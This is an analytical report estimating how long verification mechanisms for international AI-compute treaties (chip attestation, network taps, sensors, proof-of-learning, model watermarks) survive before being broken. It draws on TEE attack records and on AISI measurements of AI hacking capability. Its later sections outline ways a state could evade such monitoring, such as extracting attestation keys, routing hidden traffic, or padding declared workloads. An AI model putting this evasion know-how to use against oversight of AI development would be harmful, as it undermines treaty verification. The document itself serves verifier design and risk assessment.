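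*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need. The tasks include finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

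Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. The longest task in the set is only 12 hours, so the test could no longer show the model's limit. AISI also restricted how much text each model could process, to keep results comparable over time, and says this understates what the models can do.

In a second kind of test, models had to attack a small simulated company network, starting with access to it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a different attack, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI comments quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

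These results measure progress in hacking, not how quickly verification schemes break. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests didn't include extracting an attestation key from a processor or forging a proof-of-learning. For over half of the tasks in the main set, AISI used experts' estimates of how long a person would take instead of timing anyone.

Documented discoveries of vulnerabilities in the relevant kinds of code are harder to interpret. Google's team found five vulnerabilities in its 2025 review of the TDX firmware. The team used AI tools, but it also had the source code and Intel's help, so it would be wrong to credit AI with all five. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, but it doesn't describe particular flaws.

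Estimates of future break rates are therefore extrapolations. If the best models could reliably do 12-hour tasks in May 2026 and progress continued at one of AISI's two measured rates, they would reach tasks that take an expert 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, two and a half years later at the faster rate and a little over four years later at the slower one. They would get there sooner if Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 mark the start of a faster trend. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Some attacks would also still need a person to do physical work, such as soldering an interposer onto a circuit board, even if a model could analyse firmware for months.

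AI would probably shorten the lives of neglected schemes most. Until now, an obscure watermark could survive because no specialist thought breaking it was worth a month of work. If AI can do the same work for a few hundred dollars of computing, curiosity is reason enough to try. Statistical checks on training are especially exposed because an attacker can test attempts on its own computers, without access to any special hardware.

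Secret flaws might also come to light sooner. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers rarely found the same flaws partly because they used different methods. If both sides start searching with similar models, they should find the same flaws more often, and the five-year median from 2002 to 2016 would overstate how long flaws stay secret. A state with a better model than anyone else could still keep its discoveries to itself.

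Defenders can use these tools before release, when fixing a flaw is cheapest, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on how to do it. Doing so should remove many of the flaws that would have broken a scheme in its first year or two. This works best for software and firmware, because the vendor can search them again with each new model and send out fixes. A chip maker can search a design only with the models that exist before manufacture, but the prover can keep searching the finished chip with every model released while it is in use.

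## How is the record turned into a survival estimate?

A verifier can estimate survival from the record by dividing the number of breaks by the years that schemes spent exposed to attack, then projecting that rate forward. For SGX, the same history of attacks gives a new mechanism a 20 per cent chance of lasting two years if the eight processor families count as eight cases, or 60 per cent if SGX counts as one. If a mechanism catches 90 per cent of violations while it works and 10 per cent after a break, its chance of catching a violation two years after release is 26 per cent using the lower survival estimate and 58 per cent using the higher one.

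### Survival curves

Statisticians describe lifetimes with a survival function, S(t), which is the chance that a scheme lasts longer than t years. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance per unit of time that a scheme still standing at age t breaks. Either one determines the other, as Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect*. If the hazard has a constant value k, survival decays exponentially:

S(t) = e^(−kt)

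If the hazard rate k is 0.5 per year, the probability that a scheme survives two years, S(2), is 37 per cent. Because the hazard is constant, a scheme that has stood for five years is as likely to be broken next month as one released yesterday.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t) from the data without assuming any shape for the hazard. The estimate starts at 100 per cent and, each time a scheme breaks, falls proportionally by the fraction of schemes under observation that broke at that age. An unbroken scheme counts as under observation until its record ends, then drops out without lowering the estimate. The table shows the estimate for four TEE designs, counting only attestations forged by software as breaks.

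| Age | Event | Designs under observation | Share that survived | S(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | SEV breaks | 4 | 3 in 4 | 75% |
| 3.0 years | SGX breaks | 3 | 2 in 3 | 50% |
| 3.8 years | Record of TDX ends, unbroken | 2 | No break | 50% |
| 4.6 years | SEV-SNP breaks | 1 | None | 0% |

Leaving TDX out would cut the three-year survival estimate from 50 to 33 per cent. Treating TDX as if it had been broken in November 2026 would cut the four-year estimate from 50 to 25 per cent. SEV-ES and Nvidia's H100 are missing because the record gives no clear date for a software-only forgery on either.

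Four designs are too few for a reliable curve. The standard error of the 50 per cent figure is 25 percentage points, and the final drop to zero depends entirely on SEV-SNP. If the oldest design were still unbroken, the curve would stay flat for ever, as if that design could never break.

### The pooled cases

The next table includes physical attacks, because a treaty verifier would face a prover who owns the machines.

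| Scheme | Clock starts | First full break | Years survived | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 2015 | August 2018 | About 3 | 7 years if side channels do not count |
| AMD SEV | June 2017 | August 2019 | 2.2 | Early design with known weaknesses |
| AMD SEV-ES | August 2019 | August 2021 | 2.0 | AMD excludes physical attacks |
| AMD SEV-SNP | March 2021 | August 2021 | 0.4 | 4.6 years if physical attacks do not count |
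| Intel TDX | January 2023 | October 2025 | 2.8 | Unbroken at 3.8 years if physical attacks do not count |
| Nvidia H100, confidential mode | 2023 | October 2025 | 1.8 to 2.8 | Month of launch |
| Proof-of-learning | March 2021 | August 2021 | 0.4 | 1.4 years if the designers' objections hold |
| Twelve image-model watermarks | 2017 to 2021 | 2019 to 2023 | Under 1 to about 4 | Some designs appeared earlier as preprints |
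| Eight language-model fingerprints | January 2024 to August 2025 | September 2025 | 0.1 to 1.7 | EditMF failed only some tests |
| Domain-specific watermarks | May 2025 | None | At least 1.4 | Partial break only |

Of the 28 schemes in the table, 27 have been broken. Only SGX, SEV and TDX clearly lasted more than two years, though another six may have, depending on the exact dates. So between 11 and 33 per cent of the broken schemes lasted that long.

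Applying that range to a new chip would be a mistake, because 20 of the 27 broken schemes are watermarks or fingerprints. The breaks also come from only about ten studies. The table leaves out newer training checks, such as proof-of-training-data, because they would add years of calendar time but little exposure to attack.

### A rate from breaks and years of exposure

With so few cases, the verifier also has to allow for uncertainty about the rate. The simplest Bayesian method assumes that every scheme in the group has the same constant but unknown hazard, λ.

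The calculation starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of λ is before looking at the data. A common vague choice makes the density proportional to 1/λ. This gives the range from 0.01 to 0.1 breaks per year the same weight as the range from 0.1 to 1. If the group suffers n breaks in T years of exposure, the probability of that record is proportional to

λⁿ e^(−λT)

Multiplying this by the prior gives the updated density for λ, which is proportional to

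λⁿ⁻¹ e^(−λT)

This is a gamma distribution with an average of n/T, the number of breaks per year of exposure. For any particular λ, a new scheme lasts t years with probability e^(−λt). Averaging that probability over the updated distribution gives

S(t) = (T / (T + t))ⁿ

T includes how long each broken scheme lasted and how long each unbroken scheme has stood so far. An unbroken scheme therefore raises T but not n. For software attacks on the four TEE designs above, n is 3 and T is 13.6 years, so a new design has a 66 per cent chance of lasting two years. Without TDX's 3.8 years, that chance would be 57 per cent.

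The eight SGX processor families lasted a combined nine years before their first data leaks. With eight breaks in nine years, the chance of lasting two years is (9/11)⁸, or about 20 per cent. If SGX counts as one design that lasted three years, the chance is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

These figures are slightly higher than a fixed rate would give. At exactly 8/9 of a break per year, two-year survival would be 17 per cent, and at exactly 1/3 it would be 51 per cent. Uncertainty about the rate raises the average because a lower rate than expected increases survival more than an equally higher rate reduces it. The effect is stronger when SGX is counted as one case, because a single break gives so little information about the rate.

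### Eight cases or one?

Counting each processor family separately makes the rate look better established than it is, because a single attack, Foreshadow, accounts for three of the eight breaks. Counting SGX as one design avoids that error but discards the evidence from later processors.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a break. The 20 per cent figure counts each family as broken at its first data leak, whereas the 60 per cent figure counts SGX as broken at its first forged attestation. Seven of the eight families have a recorded forgery, and Comet Lake had gone three years without one when the table in *SGX.Fail* ended in 2023. Counting to the first forgery gives seven breaks in 14 years and a two-year survival chance of 39 per cent. About half the gap between the 20 and 60 per cent figures therefore comes from the definition of a break, and the rest from how the calculation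 groups related cases.

| Cases counted | Breaks (n) | Years of exposure (T) | Chance of lasting two years | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight SGX families, to first data leak | 8 | 9 | 20% | 3% |
| The same, with two doubtful launches moved to 2019 | 8 | 12 | 29% | 6% |
| Four rounds of SGX discoveries, 2015 to 2022 | 4 | 7 | 37% | 12% |
| Eight SGX families, to first forgery | 7 | 14 | 39% | 12% |
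| SGX as one design | 1 | 3 | 60% | 38% |
| Six TEE designs, any route | 6 | 12.6 | 41% | 13% |
| Four TEE designs, software only | 3 | 13.6 | 66% | 39% |
| Proof-of-learning | 1 | 0.42 | 17% | 8% |
| Nine language-model fingerprints | 8 | 6.8 | 13% | 1% |

The best grouping depends on what is new about the mechanism. The processor families are the closer match for a new chip that reuses an established TEE design, since attackers already have methods and tools for that design. If the design itself is new, the verifier should count designs rather than processor families. The row for six TEE designs still counts some attacks twice, because one attack broke both SEV-ES and SEV-SNP and another broke both TDX and the H100.

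All nine fingerprint records end with the same study, so the result, though it looks precise, is weak evidence about how long a fingerprint lasts.

The choice of prior matters most when there are few cases. Ord, following the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every hazard rate up to some maximum the same density. If that maximum is high, the exponent in the formula rises from n to n + 1. The estimate from eight families then falls only from 20 to 16 per cent, but the estimate from SGX alone falls from 60 to 36 per cent. A verifier who quotes 60 per cent is therefore relying heavily on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

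The 1/λ prior also fails when a group has no breaks (n = 0), because the formula then gives every new scheme a 100 per cent chance of surviving for any length of time. Laplace's prior gives T/(T + t), which is much more reasonable.

### Does the risk fall with age?

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one published three years ago. If verification schemes behave this way, a verifier should trust an old unbroken scheme more than a new one.

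The hazard can fall because makers repair their schemes, or because the weak schemes break early and leave the strong ones behind. Suppose half of new schemes have a constant hazard of 1 per year and the other half 0.05. The average hazard starts at about 0.53. After three years, most of the weak schemes have been broken and the average among the survivors is 0.10, though no scheme has become stronger. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on mortality, credits Vaupel and Yashin with demonstrating this effect in 1985.

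The NIST contest fits the second explanation. Bernstein and Lange (2020) report in *Crypto horror stories* that researchers had attacked eight of the 69 entrants by the end of 2017, some successfully within days. The hazard was about 0.36 per year over the whole first round, then fell to about 0.06 among the survivors. Bernstein counted only the original 2017 versions, so later repairs can't explain the fall. Reduced attention could explain part of it, especially for entrants that NIST had dropped.

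The Bayesian formula already includes this kind of decline. Each year that a new scheme survives adds a year to T and nothing to n. The blog post *The Lindy Effect*, which shares its title with Ord's paper, sets out this update. If a new mechanism lasts two years, the SGX-as-one-design estimate for the next two years rises from 60 to 71 per cent. The eight-family estimate rises only from 20 to 26 per cent, because two years without a break count for less against eight earlier breaks. Neither increase is justified if nobody tried to break the mechanism during those years.

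Some versions of the Lindy argument use only a scheme's age. The physicist Richard Gott reasoned that an observer probably isn't seeing something at the very beginning or very end of its life. This gives a 95 per cent chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. Gott tested the method on 44 Broadway plays, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within their ranges. For software attacks on TDX, the range is about five weeks to 148 years, which is too wide to be useful for planning. Ord also shows that such estimates can be right at the stated rate and still be very inaccurate for individual cases.

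### Could the risk rise instead?

The hazard may rise while a mechanism is in use, as attackers' tools and interest grow. Ord finds that the Lindy effect can still hold if the hazard grows as a power of age and its overall size is uncertain, so a long life can still be evidence of a strong scheme. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. It also fades with time if every possible hazard is above some minimum, and a determined state would set such a minimum for any scheme its specialists can break.

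Suppose the hazard starts at 1/3 per year, the average rate when SGX is counted as one design. If it stays constant, the chance of surviving two years is 51 per cent. If it doubles every two years, the chance falls to 38 per cent, and if it doubles every year, to 24 per cent. These doubling times are only illustrations, since AISI's measurements of hacking ability can't be converted into breaks per year.

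*Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* describes an early sign of new tools reaching cryptography, an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was partway through evaluation as a possible standard. The attack roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits. For a scheme with 128 bits of security, that would reduce the work from about 2¹²⁸ operations to about 2⁶⁴. HAWK isn't in use, and the attack doesn't carry over to its relative Falcon, which NIST is standardising. One result isn't enough to show that the hazard is rising, but a verifier should collect evidence of this kind.

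### What data would settle it?

A first test is to fit a Weibull distribution, a model of lifetimes with a parameter that is below one if the hazard falls with age and above one if it rises. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) applies this test to how long entries in a database of facts stay current. Another distribution fitted those data better, but the hazard still fell for most of the observed period. The 28 pooled schemes are too few and too closely related for the same test to be convincing.

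Even a large sample could mislead, because a scheme's age is the current year minus its release year, which makes the effects of all three hard to separate. Stronger designs released in later years could hide improvements in attackers' tools. A verifier could compare schemes of similar design at the same age in different years. If two-year-old schemes break more often in 2026 than in 2018, despite similar scrutiny, better tools are a likely reason.

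Repeated tests of one unchanged design would be more informative. An inspectorate could hire a new team every year, give it the same budget and record the hours it spends. If later teams succeed faster without seeing earlier teams' findings, then tools or public knowledge have improved. To find out whether repairs have made the design harder to break, the inspectorate could give the old and repaired versions to equally skilled teams and compare how long they take.

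Recording hours would also help resolve a dispute about how to measure exposure. *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks* (Brown, 2021) proposes ways to estimate the risk of future or secret attacks. Bernstein describes Brown's model as assuming that enough searching will eventually break any scheme, at a rate that differs between schemes. He objects that the model is hard to test, because its defender can always say that an unbroken scheme needed more searching. A verifier with records of the effort spent could at least check predictions for groups of similar schemes.

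### From survival to detection

A government mainly wants to know whether the mechanism will catch a violation. Let d₀ be the chance of detection while the mechanism works and d₁ the chance after a break. The chance of detecting a violation at time t is

D(t) = S(t) · d₀ + (1 − S(t)) · d₁

With d₀ at 0.9 and d₁ at 0.1, a two-year survival chance of 20 per cent gives

D(2) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

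A 60 per cent chance of survival gives 0.58. For a violation at a random moment in the first two years, the figures are 49 and 71 per cent, because the mechanism is more likely to be working early on.

The detection chance after a break, d₁, is above zero because a treaty would have other sources of evidence, such as whistleblowers. Improving those sources can matter as much as improving the mechanism. If they raised d₁ from 0.1 to 0.5, detection at two years would be 58 per cent even on the pessimistic survival estimate. Tripling the survival chance and leaving the other sources unchanged would give the same result.

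The formula assumes that a state doesn't time its violation according to whether the mechanism has broken. But a state will know when it has found a break, and may wait until then to cheat. Its chance of being caught is then 10 per cent on either survival estimate. The chance that it gets such an opportunity within two years is 80 per cent on the eight-family estimate and 40 per cent if SGX counts as one design.

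A second mechanism reduces the opportunity if it fails independently of the first. If each has a 20 per cent chance of lasting two years, the chance that at least one lasts is 36 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance, it is 84 per cent. According to Brown's abstract, the benefit comes mainly from independence between attacks. Two checks that rely on the same host processor are not independent, since TEE.fail broke TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode together.

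### Repairs and secret breaks

Survival to the first break understates the value of a mechanism that its maker can repair. Over repeated cycles, the share of time it works is

U / (U + H + R)

where U is the average time until someone finds a break, H is how long the break then stays secret and R is how long the repair takes after disclosure. Suppose U is one year and everyone learns of each break at once, so that H is zero. With a repair time of 52 days, the median manufacturer's figure for SGX updates, the mechanism works 365 days out of every 417, or about 88 per cent of the time. Using the detection chances above, it catches 80 per cent of violations.

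The working share would be 94 per cent at HP's 25 days and 74 per cent at Lenovo's 125. Faster repair is possible. *SGX.Fail* cites a study in which 78.8 per cent of publicly catalogued software flaws had a fix by the day of disclosure. Intel has also introduced a way for the operating system on some SGX machines to install a fix and update the version reported in attestation without a BIOS update.

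Secrecy does much more damage than slow repair. If a scheme works for a year and is then exposed for 359 days, as with ÆPIC Leak, it works only half the time, and detection falls to 50 per cent. This assumes a full year of service before anyone found the flaw. If the year is instead counted up to publication, as in the published record, it includes about eight months of secrecy. That leaves about four months of sound service, and the working share falls to 25 per cent.

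A hostile state could keep a break secret for much longer. If only one break in ten stayed secret for 6.9 years, the average in RAND's study, and the others became public immediately, breaks would stay secret for about eight months on average. With a 52-day repair, the mechanism would work about 55 per cent of the time. The verifier also could not know which periods to distrust, whereas after a public break it could send inspectors or temporarily stop relying on the mechanism.

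These shares don't apply to a flaw that the maker can't repair, such as the one in the memory encryption of existing TDX servers. If the prover can open the machines, the repair time is instead the time needed to replace the hardware or put it under guard.

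## How far does the record apply to proposed AI verification mechanisms?

The record is a good guide to security features inside AI chips, a rough guide to purpose-built monitoring devices, and almost no guide to whistleblowers and spies. Judging by earlier TEE designs, a new attestation feature on AI chips has a 41 per cent chance of lasting two years unbroken. That chance falls to about 13 per cent against a state that attacks in secret. It rises again to about 57 per cent if outside experts attack the feature before its release and inspectors guard the chips. These adjustments are judgements, and the least certain is the one for how much faster a state would work than academics.

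### What researchers have proposed

Baker and colleagues identify four questions that a verifier needs to answer: whether the prover describes its large computing jobs truthfully, whether those jobs obey the rules, whether known data centres are used for undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. They consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They describe their six layers of checks as largely independent, since each could in principle answer all four questions alone.

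One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, would ensure that every chip runs a record-keeping program. The chip would then sign a certificate for each job, stating which code, data and model the job used. Ordinary remote attestation covers the software a machine starts with, and these certificates would extend it to the work the machine does afterwards.

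Two layers use separate devices. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and the verifier checks whether the sample fits the declared work. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, and the verifier uses the measurements to estimate how much computing took place. With the sensors, the verifier also reruns parts of the declared work, as in proof-of-learning. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

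*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to let a state prove its compliance without showing its models or data to a rival. During each job, hardware in the prover's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them. The prover later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides jointly build and guard. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, run the verifier's secret tests and release only the results.

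The commitments could come from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips, which are a form of TEE, or from new networking hardware that records the traffic into and out of each group of chips. The team, based largely at Oxford, suggests running both in parallel.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, surveyed many of the same ideas. Its 2026 *Summary* also describes a design in which a second computer attached to each AI chip does the monitoring. That computer could be easier to secure because it would have a lighter workload than the AI chip.

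### How much testing they have had

Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could bypass both the on-chip and the separate-device layers until researchers make substantial progress. In 2025, most of the specific problems they list were receiving little or no work. One exception was a design for monitoring hardware, which received $4.1 million in research grants in 2024. In 2025, another funder announced that it expected to provide $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms, only some of them meant for verification.

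Harack and colleagues describe components that range from widely used products to ideas without a prototype. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

Confidential computing is the most mature component. The UK's AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, to run safety tests on confidential material. The pilot shows willing partners can work this way, but none of them had a reason to forge the results. Two attacks are more relevant tests of the technology. TEE.fail bypassed the H100's confidential mode in October 2025, and DDRop forged a TDX attestation in September 2026. Both targeted commercial products of the kind a treaty system would reuse.

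MIRI warns that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key, which would let the attacker fake the chip's location. The DDRop attack did not require extracting the key.

Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip makers rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products before release. Rewards for reporting even critical hardware flaws seldom exceed $100,000, and Nvidia had no reward programme when Baker's team checked. Yet researchers keep finding vulnerabilities. Intel counted 55 for 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware.

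Small dedicated security chips have also failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel module that protects keys, despite its high security certification. One expert told Baker's team that researchers had broken every such module they had got hold of. That is one person's recollection, without a list of the modules tried, so it can't serve as a failure rate. Still, it suggests that a small, separate verification device won't necessarily be secure.

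Harack and colleagues think teams could design, build and install separate devices in perhaps as little as several months. New features on AI chips would instead take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. The longest-lived TEE design in the pooled record lasted about three years before it was broken, counting attacks by any route. A chip feature that lasted no longer could therefore be broken before enough chips had it to support a treaty.

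Separate devices avoid that delay, but several months leaves little time for testing. NIST's first round of public attack on new ciphers took about a year. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects, then testing by world-class attackers, and only then mass production, but a government in a hurry would be tempted to skip the testing.

### The closest past case for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Closest past case | Who holds it | Repair | How narrow its job is | What an attacker gains |
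|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by AI chips | Server TEEs | Prover | Firmware and keys, but not circuits | Broad, since the same chip runs the AI | False certificates for one chip, or for many if they share a key |
| Network taps and traffic recorders | Xbox One | Prover, under inspection | Replace the device | Narrow for recording, broad for analysis | Hidden traffic between chips |
| Power and heat sensors | Seals and statistical defences | Prover, under inspection | Replace the device or change the analysis | Narrow for measuring, broad for analysis | Undeclared computing |
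| Rerunning declared work | Proof-of-learning | Verifier, or both sides | Change the rules and recheck old logs | Broad | A false history for a model |
| Enclosures and cameras | Seals | Prover, under inspection | Replace them | Narrow | Unnoticed access to the machines |
| Neutral data centre | None | Both sides | Patch or replace equipment | Broad | False passes for many sites, or stolen models |

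A verifier can also revoke a device's key once it knows that the key has leaked.

The record applies most directly to attestation by AI chips, since the H100 and TDX are existing examples of it. But the companies in the TEE record were trying to keep their products secure. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the chip maker might be in the prover's own country and under its government's control, in which case the published record would understate the risk. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and that there is no known way to prove two such chips identical. A prover could therefore hand over clean samples and install altered chips. Baker's team hopes that inspectors could choose chips at random and take them apart layer by layer, though this would be slow and expensive.

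The Xbox One is a reasonable comparison for network taps because Microsoft designed its security chip to resist a hostile owner. Taps also don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Both sides could build them together, or use older types of chip simple enough for inspectors to check under a microscope.

The comparison fails because the Xbox One only had to protect itself, whereas a tap also has to see all the relevant traffic. A prover could leave the tap untouched and send data through a hidden cable or transmitter. A server connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would also fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep samples or analyse the data immediately. Connections between individual chips are about ten times faster and use proprietary hardware that would be very difficult to modify. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to tell from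 such records whether a cluster ran only its declared work. The Xbox One's twelve-year record might apply to the tap's box, but not to the software that interprets the recordings.

Sensors have a similar weakness. An AI chip may use anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its capacity, depending on the task and the program's efficiency, so power use gives only an indirect estimate of the computing done. A prover could declare a program full of unnecessary steps, run a leaner version and use the spare capacity for secret work. The verifier would then draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate reading, much as proof-of-learning accepted small errors as evidence of training that had never happened.

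The record of proof-of-learning applies most directly to mechanisms that rerun declared work. Later designs block several of the old attacks, for example by making the prover commit in advance to a random order for the data. Sensors could also limit how much computing power a cheat can spend on a forgery. But the prover writes the training program, which allows a new attack in which the program could copy finished weights hidden in the data instead of learning anything. Committing to a data order also doesn't work for some kinds of training, because the model generates new data as it learns and nobody can fix the order beforehand.

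Verifiers that learn of a new forgery method can test old logs for it, an advantage that sensors and seals lack. A state that cheats successfully this year may therefore still be caught in three years.

No scheme in the record resembles the neutral data centre. Both sides would guard it, so installing an interposer there would be hard. But the centre would be the most valuable target in the system, because an attacker who controlled its tests could make forbidden work from many sites pass them. Harack and colleagues note that no civilian AI data centre is currently thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

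Break rates for hardware and software have no bearing on personnel checks, such as whistleblowing and interviews, whose strength depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The papers on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini list 287 and 1,254 contributors, respectively. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as three layers of verification, but say their reliability is unclear. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, because a government could give the secret work to a small, trusted group. AI systems that write code and run experiments would make that group even smaller.

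### Why a state might succeed sooner

A state can spend far more than the researchers behind the published attacks. Ten thousand H100s are worth about $300 million. A state that wanted to use them for forbidden work could reasonably spend a tenth as much, $30 million, on defeating the verification system, which is enough to pay 300 rewards of $100,000.

Even if inspectors watched every declared chip, a state could also practise its attack on a few undeclared ones in a laboratory, damage as many as necessary and bring only the finished method to the data centre. Most academic teams have only a handful of machines, and they can't order a chip maker to hand over its internal documents, as a state might.

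Both sides would insist on examining the verification equipment, so the prover would receive its designs. Harack and colleagues argue that publishing the designs and offering large prizes for finding flaws could attract more hostile testing than even the great powers could do alone. But outsiders would have to find the flaws before the prover did, and report them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the checks and keeping others secret, so that a cheating prover can't practice evading all of them.

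A state would also keep a successful attack secret. RAND found that privately held software flaws stayed secret for a median of five years, which is longer than any TEE design in the pooled record lasted before it was broken.

### Why one break may not be enough

A prover hiding a large training run would have to keep up the deception across thousands of chips, and inspectors could make that risky by examining only a sample. Suppose a state alters 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they recognise every altered chip they see, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 78 per cent. The recognition rate could be much lower, since 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than guessing in the Los Alamos experiment.

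Random inspection is of little use if altering one device is enough to defeat the scheme. If one device in 100,000 has been altered, inspecting 300 at random has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Harack and colleagues also distinguish between schemes that can be defeated by altering one device and those that require altering many, and this distinction should influence the design. Inspectors have many chances to catch a prover who must tamper with every chip, but only one if the prover can tamper with a gateway that handles all of a data centre's traffic, so they should check every such gateway individually.

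Arms control has precedents for this kind of monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. After examining 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, they recommend continuous electronic monitoring for AI, with visits to investigate anything suspicious. They add that inspection rules for AI would need constant revision, and that a senior AI engineer can earn several times an international inspector's salary.

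Frequent electronic checks could make it harder to remove chips to tamper with them. Every few seconds, a verifier might send each chip a coded question that can be answered only with the chip's private key. The check fails if the prover has already copied the key, because another device can then reply. AI chips also break down often, so a missing answer would not prove cheating.

A larger operation also has more people who could expose it. If each of 50 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be about 39 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for five people. Inspectors and whistleblowers therefore give more protection against physical tampering on thousands of servers than against software attacks, which need fewer people.

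### Are the layers really independent?

Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three technical layers has a 50 per cent chance of failing within two years. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 12.5 per cent. Now suppose each layer still has a 50 per cent chance of failing, but there is a 30 per cent chance of a flaw that defeats all three at once, and the rest of the risk comes from flaws separate to each layer. The chance that all three fail rises to 32 per cent.

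A shared vendor could easily create such a flaw. The easiest way to rerun a prover's work exactly is to use the same kind of chip, and a back door hidden in that chip by its maker could corrupt both the certificates and the check meant to catch false ones. To avoid this, Baker and colleagues suggest converting the prover's program to run on hardware the verifier trusts. Simulating the original chip would avoid the conversion, but one expert they interviewed said it would take about 10,000 times as much computing.

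Attestation keys raise the same problem. A chip maker typically uses its own root key to certify the keys in individual chips. A cheat who steals one chip's key can impersonate that chip, but one who steals the root key, or orders the maker to misuse it, could create any number of false chips in a day. Inspectors would not detect this by looking for tampering, since no chip would have been tampered with. The verifier could reduce the risk by registering each chip's key in person and accepting no others. A prover would then need to extract the key from every chip it wanted to misuse, unless the maker had kept copies.

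Some layers also interfere with each other. Confidential computing may encrypt the data passing between chips, and a network tap can't interpret encrypted data without the key. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the keys under strict limits, or switching confidential computing off during normal operation and testing it on a small fraction of the hardware. The second option would leave most chips without confidential computing so that the network taps could work.

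The two systems that Harack and colleagues describe produce commitments independently, since one relies on keys inside the AI chips and the other on networking hardware. But both send their evidence to the neutral data centre, where a flaw in the computers could defeat both.

The six layers also do not cover every kind of cheating equally well. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a state can choose the kind that is hardest to detect, so the strength of verification depends on how many independent checks apply to that kind. Attestation shows what a chip is doing only if the verifier knows the chip exists. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular permission, but the verifier would first have to find the factories and account for older chips by other means. Detecting hidden data centres would depend heavily on tracking chip sales and on intelligence agencies.

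Whistleblowing and interviews also share a weakness, because a prover that used a small group of loyal staff would defeat both. A cautious verifier should therefore treat the six layers as perhaps three independent ones: the technical checks, the prover's own staff, and foreign intelligence. That count is a judgement, and better design could raise it. Harack and colleagues suggest that the verifier, the prover and a third party each supply a device to record the same traffic, with an alarm if the records disagree. A cheating prover would then have to defeat three designs in the same way at the same time.

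### A worked example: new attestation on AI chips

Suppose a chip maker adds a new attestation feature to its next AI chip, and two rival states consider relying on it. The prover will own the chips, so the best starting point is the record of six TEE designs broken by any route. That record implies 0.48 breaks a year and a 41 per cent chance that the feature lasts two years. Each adjustment below changes this rate, which then goes into the same survival formula as before.

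| Step | Change to the break rate | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|
| Record of six TEE designs | None | 41% |
| Judgement: a state attacks harder than academics | Doubles | 19% |
| Judgement: attackers find breaks before anyone publishes them | Rises by a quarter | 13% |
| Judgement: outside experts attack the feature before release | Halves | 34% |
| Judgement: inspectors prevent physical attacks | Halves | 57% |

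Doubling the rate for a state attacker is the least certain step, and no published data show what the multiplier should be. A state has more money and access than a university, but researchers have already studied TEEs intensively, so ten times the staff would probably not find flaws ten times as fast.

The increase of a quarter allows for the delay between finding a break and publishing it. The six designs lasted 2.1 years on average. If someone found each break five months before publication, the average would fall to about 1.7 years and the rate would rise by about a quarter. A much larger allowance would be hard to justify, because SEV-SNP lasted only five months.

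Halving the rate to account for hostile testing is cautious compared with the NIST contest, where the yearly rate among the survivors fell to about a sixth of its first-round level. But chips are more complicated than ciphers, and testers would have only the weeks or months before manufacture. The adjustment applies only if the maker waits to release the chip until it has fixed the flaws that testers find.

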